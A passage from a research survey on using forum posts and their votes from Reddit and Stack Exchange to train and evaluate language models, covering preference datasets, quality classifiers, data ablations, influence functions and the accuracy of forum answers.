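Their models are long outdated, but their Stack Exchange method is still in use. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF*, trained a reward model on a Stack Exchange dataset filtered the same way, using the same pairwise loss, and then applied reinforcement learning to Llama-7B. The model's answers became more detailed and better structured, but also longer, more repetitive and less varied. Xu and Zubiaga report this pattern for reinforcement learning in general, including on a second task whose preferences came from language models, so forum votes can't be the only cause.

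### Controlling for posting time

Askell and colleagues' rule doesn't account for when an answer was posted. An answer posted in the first hour can collect votes from everyone who visits later, and if the site puts high-scoring answers at the top, an early lead also brings it more readers.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh, Yejin Choi and Swabha Swayamdipta released in 2022, uses timestamps to avoid favouring older comments. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. A comment counts as preferred only if it was posted after the other comment and still got a higher score (*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, 2026). The older ELI5 dataset, also from Reddit, did not use timestamps and so risked favouring older comments (*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning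 from Human Feedback*, 2024).

The rule discards many pairs. If the Python answers had appeared on Reddit in the order loop, set, dictionary, complaint, only two of the six pairs would survive: dictionary over loop and dictionary over set. If the dictionary answer had come first, none would survive, because each later comment would have scored lower than those before it. The loss is acceptable for SHP because Reddit is so large. The rule avoids the advantage of early posting without measuring it, and it doesn't control for other reasons a comment might win votes.

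### Replies as critiques

Forum users often explain in replies what is wrong with an answer, which they can't do with a vote. In *Shepherd* (2023), Wang, Yu and colleagues at Meta used such replies to train a 7-billion-parameter model to criticise other models' output. They treated the post as a question, each top-level comment as an answer and each reply to that comment as a possible critique.

Most replies are not critiques, so the team searched for phrases of agreement ("you're right", "indeed") and disagreement ("incorrect", "beg to differ"). They also kept a reply if the answer's author edited the answer after the reply appeared. An edit is arguably better evidence than votes, because it suggests that the author, who had the most reason to object, accepted the point.

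Votes then helped to remove bad critiques. A reply saying that the answer was wrong needed a score above 2 and higher than the answer's. In the Python thread, a reply pointing out that a set loses the order would pass with 3 votes, since the set suggestion has only 1. For a reply that broadly agreed with the answer and suggested improvements, the team looked for a score of at least 10 on the answer and some support for the reply.

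The team also discarded jokes, profanity and posts with links, and took Reddit data from only 16 subreddits, nearly all in the "Ask" family. The remaining text was still informal; one training example begins "You are obviously wrong" and ends with a request that someone kill Internet Explorer.

To supplement the forum data, Wang and colleagues collected 1,317 critiques from paid experts, at a quoted price of $8 each. They found the forum critiques more informative and diverse than the paid ones, but adding the paid ones improved the model. With GPT-4 as judge, the finished model's critiques beat its competitors' in 53–87% of comparisons. In human ratings, the model roughly tied with the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

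### Votes as a test

Gritta and colleagues built HumanRankEval to test models rather than train them. For each question, they calculated the probability that a model assigned to each of four human-written answers. For an answer a of C characters, the measure is

ℓ(a) = (1/C) × log p(a | question)

where dividing by C stops long answers from losing merely because they are long. They then correlated these four numbers with the votes and averaged the correlations over all 7,000 questions. A model does well if it gives higher probability to the answers that voters liked. The model never has to write anything, so the test is cheap to run.

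One dataset covers fairly objective subjects, such as physics, LaTeX and Python, because its creators expected voters there to agree. It includes only answers with at least five votes, and when two answers tied, it keeps only one.

On instruction-tuned models from 2023, the scores had a correlation of 0.96 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the replies of two anonymous chatbots. MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades the replies, had a correlation of 0.92 with Arena, and a leaderboard made up mostly of knowledge tests had a correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that votes on well-chosen questions are more than noise. But Arena's ratings also depend on what people like, so if forum voters and Arena voters both enjoy a confident tone, that would also make the two measures agree.

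### The DCLM quality classifier

*DataComp-LM* probably made the most influential use of Reddit votes as quality labels, to select good pages from Common Crawl. It used fastText, a fast text classifier that works from the words and word pairs on a page, and trained it on 400,000 documents. Half were positive examples of "high quality" and half were a random sample of web pages. The classifier gave every page a probability of belonging with the positives, and *DataComp-LM* kept the top 10%.

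The choice of positive examples made a large difference. The best set included 100,000 items from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and responses for training chatbots. The rest, presumably also 100,000, came from ELI5. Each of these consisted of a question and its top-scoring answer, and the researchers kept a thread only if:

- the question had a score of at least 0;
- the best answer had a score of at least 5;
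- there were at least three comments.

If the top answers tied, they took the longest.

They compared this set with more traditional ideas of quality by training a 7-billion-parameter model on the pages that each version of the classifier selected. CORE combines scores from a group of tests, mostly of language understanding and question answering.

| Positive examples | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
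| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit (OpenWebText2) | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |

The last row comes from a separate comparison with the same training settings. It suggests that, on CORE, selecting pages that resembled Wikipedia was worse than using no classifier. The MMLU figures are all close to the 25% that guessing would give. With better training settings, the model trained on the winning selection reached 38.3 on MMLU, compared with 25.5 without the classifier.

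Reddit votes helped select both the best and the worst sets of positive examples. The votes were on links to outside pages in OpenWebText2 and on explanations written by users in ELI5. The result is consistent with the idea that votes on answers are more informative than votes on links, but the experiment can't establish it. Half of the best set was synthetic text from OpenHermes, which nobody had voted on, and the researchers did not report a classifier with only ELI5 answers as positives. The better results could come from the question-and-answer format, from OpenHermes, or from ELI5's plain explanatory style. A random selection of ELI5 answers might have done nearly as well as the top-scoring ones.

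The classifier also makes odd mistakes. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a similarly built classifier and found that it gave some nonsensical pages a 100% probability of being high quality and some informative, well-written pages 0%. One cause is that the negative examples are a random sample of filtered web pages, which includes plenty of good writing, so the classifier learns to give low scores to ordinary web prose.

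Other developers still adopted the approach. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses the original classifier alongside a second one, whose positive examples include pages that a language model rated as educational. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) tested the same positive examples and, separately, the highest-scoring pages of its own corpus. As with Olmo 3, the preferences of one subreddit's voters have therefore influenced the selection of pages unrelated to Reddit.

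### What voters reward

Unlike paid annotators, who work from instructions, voters decide for themselves what deserves a vote. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang et al., 2026) measured what predicts people's choices in seven fields, using data that included Stack Overflow, the mathematics site of Stack Exchange and several subreddits. On r/Jokes, the best predictors of upvotes were how shareable a joke was and how well it misdirected the reader. Those qualities suit a humour forum, but people also upvote posts about subjects such as tax law, where being shareable or misleading does not make an answer good.

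Banerjee and colleagues say that Reddit scores reflect humour, visibility and community norms as well as helpfulness, but they don't measure the effect of humour. In Shepherd, Wang and colleagues excluded entertainment subreddits, a precaution that suggests a similar concern.

*Data Checklist* (2024) estimated how much a model can learn about SHP's labels from the text of the comments. The estimate was 0.117 on an information measure, but only 0.031 once the model already knew the difference in length. This suggests that roughly three quarters of the learnable signal overlaps with length. Some of that overlap is legitimate, because a full explanation is often more helpful than a one-line reply, but a model can learn to prefer longer comments without learning to prefer better explanations.

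The evidence on tone is less direct. Spangher and colleagues trained a model to predict people's choices from the text alone, then had two annotators examine texts that scored far higher with the model than on a list of explicit criteria. Of these texts, 62% had identifiable features in common, most often clear writing or a twist that surprised the reader or widened the topic. The texts came from all seven fields, not just from forums. Banerjee and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an assertive style swayed paid annotators, and anonymous voters are probably no more resistant.

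Acceptance is a weak label in its own way, because the asker who chooses the answer didn't know it beforehand. On the mathematics site, Spangher and colleagues wrote programs to check features such as whether the formulas were correct, and these barely predicted acceptance. Their AUC, the chance of ranking an accepted answer above an unaccepted one, was at most 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. Criteria that a language model judged, such as "every inference warranted" and a brief, clear argument, reached 0.65–0.66. Askers may still care about correctness, since automatic checks on informal proofs are crude, and if most answers on the site are right, correctness can't separate them. A later section covers how often popular answers are right.

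### Attempts to correct the labels

In a standard preference pair, a comment that won by 12 votes to 11 counts as much as one that won by 500 to 3. *VPO* (2024) instead uses the two scores to set a target probability that one comment is better than the other, so a narrow win affects training less than a large one. It also takes at most five pairs from each post so that very busy threads don't dominate.

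Spangher and colleagues looked for features that predicted votes without reflecting the quality of the text, such as the time of posting, and removed their influence in one of three ways. They deleted surface features such as signatures and links from the text, compared only items that shared a feature such as length, or subtracted a feature's estimated effect from the model's score. On upvotes for r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit for short fiction, removing 70 such features lowered the full model's AUC from 0.79 to 0.74, a loss of about a sixth of its margin above chance. The remaining margin may still include biases that nobody thought to look for.

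Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on SHP's preferred comments and then on its comment pairs, using a method that needs no separate reward model. A language model judged the models' answers to 2,048 prompts against reference answers. All three models performed worse after training on SHP than before it. Training on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators compared chatbot answers under written guidelines, improved them steadily as the amount of data grew. Restricting SHP by subject and filtering it by score didn't close the gap.

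Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the preference signal is at fault. They also raise another explanation, which their experiment doesn't rule out. The model was trained on Reddit comments but compared against chatbot answers, and a model that has learned to write like a Redditor will lose that comparison however good the votes are. Paying annotators to relabel the same comments would separate the two explanations.

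The study also weakens the argument that votes are attractive because they are free. Synthetic pairs, written by one small language model and judged by a larger one, cost about a cent each. At every budget where Banerjee and colleagues trained on both synthetic and human pairs, the synthetic pairs matched or beat every human source, including SHP. The comparison puts SHP at a disadvantage because it assumes the full price of $1.30 per pair, although extracting pairs from Reddit costs very little. But SHP's results levelled off or declined as the number of pairs grew to 10,000, so a larger supply of free pairs would not obviously have helped.

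## What forum text adds to a model: training experiments

Apart from any value their votes have as labels, forum posts can also be used as plain text for pretraining. To measure what that text contributes, researchers run ablations, in which they train two models on data that differs in one ingredient and compare their test scores. Each comparison takes a separate training run, so the published ones mostly involve small models, often of about 1.5 billion parameters. These models are weak by current standards, but the differences between them can still be informative. The harder problem is that forum text usually comes bundled with other data, which makes its own effect difficult to isolate.

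### Removing sources from the Pile

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues sorted the Pile's 22 components into nine groups. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus and nine more, each without one group. They then fine-tuned every model on the same set of questions and answers and tested it on 27 question-answering datasets.

The table gives the results for six of the groups, as percentage changes from the model trained on everything.

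| Group removed | Forum text in the group | Share of data removed | Average change | Common-sense tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl pages | Any forum pages in the crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −8.0 |
| Books | None | 7% | −2.7 | −6.5 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | None, but Reddit votes selected the pages | 7% | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Wikipedia | None | 2% | −0.3 | −4.4 |
| Code and mathematics | Stack Exchange | 19% | −0.1 | −5.8 |
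| Social | Hacker News and Ubuntu chat logs | 1% | +0.4 | −3.5 |

No row isolates forum posts, because Stack Exchange shares a group with GitHub code and mathematics problems, and Hacker News shares one with emails and film subtitles. The Pile also has no Reddit comments to remove. Removing the group that includes Stack Exchange changed the average by only 0.1%. But the 27 datasets don't require any coding, as Longpre and colleagues point out, so they wouldn't measure the most obvious benefit of a programming site.

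The smaller differences are also unreliable. All nine removals lowered the common-sense score, even the one that took out only 1% of the data. Removing Wikipedia improved the score on one group of reading tests by 7.2%. Each condition had only one model, so a likely explanation is that the baseline happened to do well on some tests and badly on others. The losses from removing Common Crawl and books are large enough to take seriously, and the loss from removing the pages linked from Reddit probably is too. Longpre and colleagues attribute these losses to the variety of the removed text and recommend including as many sources as possible.

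They also tested the common objection that much forum text is abusive. They used a classifier trained on labelled forum comments to remove the most toxic pages from C4, a cleaned 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. The strictest setting removed 39% of the data and lowered the question-answering average by 2.7%. The models wrote less toxic text but also became worse at recognising toxicity. Removing the 8% of pages with the lowest toxicity scores raised the question-answering average by 1.7%.

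This conflicts with Dolma's tests, where a strict toxicity filter generally produced better models. The two teams used different classifiers and different web text, and some of the performance lost by filtering C4 may come from having less data. A developer who wants a model that can moderate a forum has a clearer reason to keep some hostile threads.

### Adding Stack Exchange to web text

*DataComp-LM* describes the opposite experiment, in which researchers added other sources to web text. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 28.8 billion tokens each. Half of the models got only web text, and the other half got 67% web text and 33% text from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv papers and GitHub, in a mixture modelled on LLaMA's. The scores below are from the CORE tests, on which 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect result.

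| Web text | Web text alone | With the added sources | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 |
| RedPajama's web portion | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 |

The extra sources helped less when the web text was better, and they lowered scores when added to the best web text, DCLM-Baseline, which is the top 10% of pages according to the classifier trained partly on ELI5 answers. Replacing a third of these pages with unfiltered text may well lower the average quality, so the researchers tried filtering the added sources with the same classifier. Scores still fell, from 31.7 with web text alone to 31.5 with filtered arXiv papers, 31.0 with Wikipedia, 30.6 with books and 30.0 with GitHub. The researchers didn't report a run with filtered Stack Exchange.

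DCLM-Baseline alone scored 31.1 in the first experiment and 31.7 in the second, at the same model size. A gap of half a point may therefore be noise, and the results for arXiv and perhaps Wikipedia are consistent with no effect.

The experiment does not show that developers no longer need Stack Exchange, as is sometimes claimed, because it added five sources together. If those sources kept their LLaMA proportions, Stack Exchange was about a ninth of the added text, or under 4% of the whole mixture. Its effect could have been positive but outweighed by that of the GitHub code. CORE also mostly tests language understanding. The DCLM-Baseline models were weak at code and mathematics, and the team added dedicated datasets for both when it trained its largest model, with 7 billion parameters.

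Filtered web text also contains many forum pages, so every model in the comparison was trained on some forum text.

### Reweighting forum pages within the web

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) had a large language model label a sample of web pages by topic and by format, with 24 categories of each, and then trained a small classifier to label the rest of a 200-billion-token corpus. Two of the formats cover forums, "Q&A Forum" with 0.8% of the tokens and "Comment Section" with 8.3%. "Comment Section" includes discussion forums because the labelling model couldn't reliably tell them from comment sections. "Knowledge Article", the closest format to an encyclopedia entry, makes up 3.6%.

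They then searched for the mixture of the 24 formats with the lowest predicted error on MMLU and HellaSwag, using much the same method later used for Olmo 3. To do this, they trained 512 models of 50 million parameters, each on a billion tokens with a different random mixture. They capped each format at 6.5 times its natural share.

The table shows the percentage of training tokens in each selected format for the mixtures and, for comparison, for the data left by two quality filters.

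| Format | Natural share | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both | After FineWeb-Edu's filter | After DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q&A Forum | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Comment Section | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge Article | 3.6 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Tutorial | 3.6 | 5.3 | 20.2 | 20.3 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Academic Writing | 2.7 | 16.8 | 1.9 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

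For MMLU, the search tripled the share of question-and-answer forums, a larger proportional increase than knowledge articles received, and left the share of comment sections almost unchanged. Forum text therefore seems to help with exam questions mainly through its question-and-answer format, and much less through open discussion. For HellaSwag, which tests everyday knowledge, the search cut both forum formats by about 40% and put a fifth of the tokens into tutorials.

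The individual weights are rough. The mixture for both tests gives question-and-answer forums 2.8%, more than the mixture for either test alone, which is hard to explain except as noise. Wettig and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions are sensitive to noise because they depend on relatively few small training runs.

To check the method, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the format mixture that targeted both tests. It averaged 53.4% over nine tests, compared with 51.6% for the natural mixture. All 24 formats had changed at once, so little of that gain can come from question-and-answer forums, which were under 3% of the text. The model improved on six of the seven tests that the mixture hadn't targeted, but its score on Social IQa, a set of questions about social situations, fell from 49.9% to 47.4%. The mixture had cut comment sections by a quarter, which may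 explain the drop, since people's conversations could teach a model about people, but the experiment can't confirm the connection.

The last two columns of the table help explain the *DataComp-LM* result. The DCLM filter raises the share of question-and-answer forums to 3.2 times its natural level and the share of comment sections to 1.5 times, so a model trained on DCLM-Baseline already gets a good deal of forum text before anyone adds the Stack Exchange dump.

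Most of the filter's benefit came from picking particular pages within each format and topic, so the increase in forum text is probably not why it works. Wettig and colleagues copied the filter's mixture of formats but filled each format with randomly chosen pages, which reproduced only 16% of the filter's average gain. Copying its mixture of topics as well raised that to 35%. For forum text, the choice of threads therefore seems to matter more than the total amount.

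### Tracing which documents matter

Ablations compare whole sources, whereas influence functions estimate the effect of a single document on a single answer. Measuring this effect exactly would require retraining the model without the document, which is infeasible for millions of documents, so influence functions approximate it from the finished model.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and L(x, θ) for its loss on a document x, which is low when the model predicts the document well. Training finds the θ that minimises the average loss over all documents. Now give x a small extra weight ε. The minimum moves, and because the gradient of the total loss must be zero at the new minimum, calculus gives the rate at which the parameters move:

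dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here ∇L(x, θ) is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss on x changes with each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves around the minimum, so parameters that the rest of the data determine tightly hardly move. Let f(θ) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. The influence of x on that answer is then

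I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

The score is positive if extra weight on the document would make the answer more likely, and negative if it would make the answer less likely.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For the smaller model, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so they used an approximation that treats the layers as independent and covers only part of each layer. Even then, ranking the full training set for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they ranked a sample of 5 million documents of 512 tokens each.

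Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones: two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. The documents that influenced the answer to one factual question were almost unrelated to those that influenced another. For mathematical questions of the same type, the same documents tended to matter whatever the numbers were. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, but to only 7.4% of mathematical questions for the smaller model and none for the larger. The influential documents for mathematical questions often demonstrated the method instead. For the larger model, the top 100 documents for each of the 20 slope questions included at least one that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or as a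 formula.

Many of these documents came from Stack Exchange. In the most influential part of the ranking for mathematical questions, Stack Exchange documents were 50 times as common as in a random sample for the smaller model and 62 times as common for the larger. The next most overrepresented source was a dataset of mathematics and trivia, at 24 and 21 times. For factual questions, that dataset ranked first, at 27 and 16 times, followed by Wikipedia at 5 and 6. The paper's main text gives a figure of only ten times for Stack Exchange, presumably because it covers more of the ranking, which brings the figures closer to 1.

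A source can't supply more than 100% of the top documents, so a factor of 62 means that Stack Exchange was at most 1.6% of the sample, yet it had a great deal of influence, at least by this measure.

Stack Exchange was also over-represented to a similar degree at the bottom of the rankings, among the documents that made the model's answers less likely. This makes the finding harder to interpret, because a document can be influential without being helpful. Some Stack Exchange pages may push a model towards a different answer or just a different way of writing it out.

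Ruis and colleagues also tried control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. One says there are 21 children on a bus and asks how many there are. Stack Exchange was over-represented for these too, so part of its influence must come from the style of the answers, perhaps the way they set out steps in order, which the model imitates even when there is nothing to work out.

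In a separate check with fine-tuning data, removing the most influential documents lowered accuracy much more than removing random ones. This supports the method in general. Nobody in the study trained a Command R model without Stack Exchange, which would directly test how much that data matters.

### A model trained only on Stack Overflow

If forum text is useful for specialised work, a model trained only on forum text should do that work well. *Skill over Scale* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2023) describes two such models, called SOBert, built at Carnegie Mellon University. They have 125 million and 762 million parameters and cost about $374 and $1,600 to train. Both are BERT-style models, which learn by filling in hidden words rather than predicting the next one. Such models are suited to sorting and labelling text but aren't designed to write it.

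The training data came from the Stack Overflow dump of March 2022. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn kept answers with at least one upvote and one comment, which left 15 million answers and 39.5 million comments, or 19 gigabytes. Each training example was one answer followed by its comments, with the code left in but without the question. Each model trained on 29 billion tokens, which took several passes over the data.

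They fine-tuned the models on four tasks:

- predicting the quality of a question;
- predicting whether a question would be closed;
- finding named items, such as programming terms, in a post;
- detecting answers that contain outdated code.

SOBert did better than every competitor on all four tasks. The competitors included general BERT models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and, on the last task, two fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters. These models are now old, and the OpenAI models were only prompted, while SOBert was fine-tuned on each task. All four tasks consist of Stack Overflow posts, so the result is good evidence that training on a forum helps a model process that forum's text, but weak evidence of any wider benefit.

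SOBert is more usefully compared with BERTOverflow, an earlier model trained on 152 million sentences from Stack Overflow. General BERT models beat BERTOverflow on most of the tasks. BERTOverflow was trained on isolated sentences, whereas SOBert was trained on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, long enough to fit most posts whole. The two models differ in other ways, but Mukherjee and Hellendoorn argue that much of Stack Overflow's value is in the links between code and the explanation around it, which are lost when the text is cut into sentences. Models trained on Dolma's single Reddit posts did better than those trained on its joined-up threads, so it may be best to keep each post intact, together with the comments that correct it, but not necessarily the entire discussion.

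### The case for reference-like text

The strongest competing evidence comes from *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which used a language model to rate web pages for educational value and trained a classifier on the ratings. The classifier reduced 15 trillion tokens of web text to 1.3 trillion, called FineWeb-Edu. A model of 1.71 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens of the filtered text scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for the unfiltered text. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%.

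Wettig and colleagues found that this filter halves the share of comment sections and quadruples the share of knowledge articles. Matching only its mixture of topics and formats, with pages chosen at random within each, reproduced 84% of the filter's average gain. Unlike with the DCLM filter, most of the benefit comes from the kind of page the filter favours, which is closer to reference text.

But the gains were mainly on tests of school and university subjects. In the same experiments, FineWeb-Edu's filter lowered scores on HellaSwag from 57.5% to 56.0% and on Social IQa from 49.9% to 47.9%, while the DCLM filter, which keeps more forum text, raised both slightly. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports a similar split for Hugging Face's small models. Training on FineWeb-Edu gave higher scores on MMLU and two sets of science questions, and training on DCLM gave higher scores on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA.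 The developers attributed this to DCLM's more varied and conversational style. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM came close to the better of the two on nearly every test.

The division doesn't hold everywhere. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) compares 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on different portions of a Portuguese corpus. The model trained on a mixture of educational and synthetic text scored 46.0% on HellaSwag, while the one trained on non-educational text scored 38.3%. Half of the mixture was synthetic, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of educational pages, but the educational filter evidently didn't prevent the model from learning everyday knowledge.

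Filtering harder for reference-like text also brings diminishing returns. Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 with a classifier that gave high scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of the data raised the question-answering average by 2.5%, but removing more than half raised it by only 0.7%.

*It's All Training* (2026) describes two models of 600 million parameters trained only on reference text, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. The Wikipedia model was trained on the same 9 billion tokens about 17 times. Neither model could produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions until the researchers fine-tuned it on chat data and exam questions. Both then scored at the level of guessing on MMLU, with 24.0% and 25.6%. A third model of the same design, trained on synthetic questions, reasoning and answers,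 scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests. A small model apparently needs questions and answers in its training data as well as accurate prose. Forums contain many of both, although a language model wrote the ones used in this experiment.

Microsoft's phi models are the best-known attempt to train on textbook-like data, an approach named in the title of the 2023 paper *Textbooks Are All You Need*. Phi-3, a later model in the family, had the highest CORE score among the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters compared in *DataComp-LM*, with 61.0 to Llama 3's 57.6. Microsoft hasn't released Phi-3's training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much textbook-like text contributed to its score.

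People's intuitions about which text is good for training are not reliable either. Sixteen graduate students and professors working with the *DataComp-LM* team judged how useful 499 web documents would be for training. The quality filter that agreed with them by far the most produced a model that scored 28.5 on CORE, while several filters that agreed with them less produced models that scored above 31. The team suggested that human curators may choose too narrow a range of documents. This is a reason to be careful about assuming that forum text is bad for models because it looks bad.

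### Popular short posts

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) does find damage from social media text, in a pilot study that continued the pretraining of existing models on Twitter/X posts. The researchers defined junk in two ways, as short and popular posts or as sensationalist ones. Models trained on junk became worse at reasoning and at understanding long texts, and they showed weaker ethical norms and undesirable personality traits.

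For forum data, the first definition is more worrying, because many of the methods described earlier treat popularity as a sign of quality. But a typical forum filter uses popularity differently. Dolma's Reddit filter combined a minimum score with a minimum length, which excludes short, catchy posts like those in the Twitter/X experiment. A Reddit corpus with only a minimum score would be much closer to the experiment's junk data. The experiment also continued training an existing model, whereas a few percent of short posts spread through a large pretraining corpus might do no measurable harm.

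### Code, reasoning, facts and conversation

Better **coding** is the benefit of forum text that people most often take for granted, but these experiments barely measure it. SOBert labels posts and can't write programs. Longpre and colleagues' tests required no coding, and neither CORE nor Wettig and colleagues' nine tests focus on it. Developers have good reasons to expect explanations attached to working code to help, but testing this properly would require training models with and without Stack Overflow and having them write software.

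The evidence is better for reasoning. In the influence rankings, Stack Exchange matters far more for simple mathematics than its size would suggest. Independently, the search for the training mixture that scores best on MMLU tripled the share of question-and-answer forums. Both results fit the idea that a model learns methods by seeing people work through problems. Neither shows that forums are the only good source of worked solutions, and synthetic questions with written-out reasoning are now a direct alternative.

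Reference text is better than forum text for **factual recall**, since Wikipedia ranked high for factual questions and Stack Exchange did not. But no single source is essential for recall. Removing Wikipedia from the Pile lowered performance on questions based on Wikipedia text by only 1.3%, less than removing books or Common Crawl did, probably because the same facts appear all over the web. For example, the influential documents for the mountain question included a trivia list and a Portuguese news story about a climber.

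The experiments provide the least evidence about **conversation**. None of them measured how well a model keeps up a dialogue, which was Google's reason for training LaMDA on so many forum conversations. HellaSwag and Social IQa are only indirect measures of this, and their results conflict. DCLM's text contains more forum pages than FineWeb-Edu's and produces better HellaSwag scores, but the mixture tuned for HellaSwag contains fewer forum pages than the web in general. DCLM's advantage on HellaSwag therefore probably comes from something other than forum text.

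### From small models to large ones

Some evidence suggests that results from small experiments carry over to larger models. *DataComp-LM* compared ten ways of preparing data and found that results at 1.4 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.96 with those at 7 billion. Even for models of about 400 million parameters, the correlation was 0.84. But 7 billion is still small, and these comparisons mainly concern large pools of web text.

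Large training runs repeat fixed-size sources such as the Stack Exchange dump more than small tests do, a problem that *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) addresses. If a developer gives LLaMA's 27 billion Stack Exchange tokens a weight of 2%, the model sees about 0.6 billion of them in a test run of 28.8 billion tokens, none twice. In a run of six trillion tokens, the same 2% comes to 120 billion, so the model sees every post more than four times. The small test therefore measures the value of text the model has not seen before, while most of the Stack Exchange text in the large run is repeated. The paper proposes controlling the amount of repetition in small experiments, and tests this on mixtures of Wikipedia, biomedical and web text with models of 124 million and 757 million parameters.

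A model's size can also change what it gets from the same text. For 36 questions that Ruis and colleagues put to both Command R models, the average correlation between the two sets of influence scores was 0.02, so a document's influence on one model hardly predicted its influence on the other. Stack Exchange was prominent for both models, though the influence of individual threads differed between them.

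Data age also affects the value of new forum posts. Longpre and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost an average of 0.41 points for each year between the collection of its pretraining text and the date of the test material, even after fine-tuning on up-to-date examples. A 20-million-parameter model lost 0.08. If the trend continues, the largest models gain the most from recent text, and experiments with small models on old dumps would understate how much large models benefit from a live forum.

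Developers run their own tests before a large training run. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one for midtraining data, in which the team trains a smaller model on half established mixture and half data from the new source. The team also looks for sudden jumps in the training loss to find bad batches of data. Most forum datasets would make up far less than half of a final mixture, so the 50/50 test is good at exposing a harmful source but doesn't show whether a forum dataset should have a weight of 1% or 5%.

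## How accurate forum answers are compared with reference text

No study appears to have had people grade forum answers and reference text on the same questions. Researchers have graded forum answers and encyclopedia entries in separate studies with different definitions of an error, so comparing the error rates would mean little. The two kinds of text can still be compared on four measures: how often they are right, how well they stay up to date, how well they cover unusual problems, and how people correct their errors.

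### Code on Stack Overflow

*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) provides the nearest thing to an error rate for accepted answers. People picked the best answer to each of 220 questions from the text alone, without seeing which one the asker had accepted. Their choice matched the accepted answer 66% of the time. Where they chose differently, the accepted answer may still be right, because more than one answer can work and the asker could try it on the real problem.

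Security code allows a stricter test because researchers can check it against known standards. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) studied code snippets from the site's Android discussions that called a security library, for example to encrypt data. They hand-labelled 1,360 snippets from answers and used those labels to train a classifier, which judged 2,474 snippets from questions. They counted a snippet as insecure only if it was clearly vulnerable, for example because it had an encryption key written into the code.

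By that standard, 1,161 of the 3,834 snippets (30%) were insecure. The share was about the same in answers (30.9%) as in questions (30.0%).

Fischer and colleagues then searched 1,305,820 free apps from Google's app store for copies of the snippets. They found copies in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps had at least one insecure snippet. One insecure snippet accounts for much of both figures. It appeared in 180,388 apps and makes an app accept any server's security certificate, so an attacker can pose as the server. The other insecure snippets appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of the total.

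Far more apps contained code found in questions than code found in answers (198,347 against 40,786), and people often post code in a question because something is wrong with it. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the code was copied from Stack Overflow, since developers could have found it elsewhere. They consider it very likely, partly because snippets with more views on the site appeared in more apps.

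Votes did little to distinguish secure code from insecure code. Answers with insecure snippets had an average score of 4.4, compared with 4.8 for answers with secure ones, so a minimum score of three, like the one used for the Pile, would keep many of both. Snippets with a security warning in the comments were copied into apps more often than snippets without one, probably because popular posts attract both copying and comments. The warnings evidently didn't deter many developers.

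Security is a hard part of programming, and all of this code is about ten years old, so the 30% figure doesn't apply to everyday questions about lists and strings. There is no comparable estimate for those questions.

### Medical advice

Medicine has more graded studies of forum advice because doctors can act as judges. *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 Reddit posts that shared a photo of a skin problem and asked for help. Three dermatologists made their own diagnoses and graded each post's most upvoted comment that offered a diagnosis.

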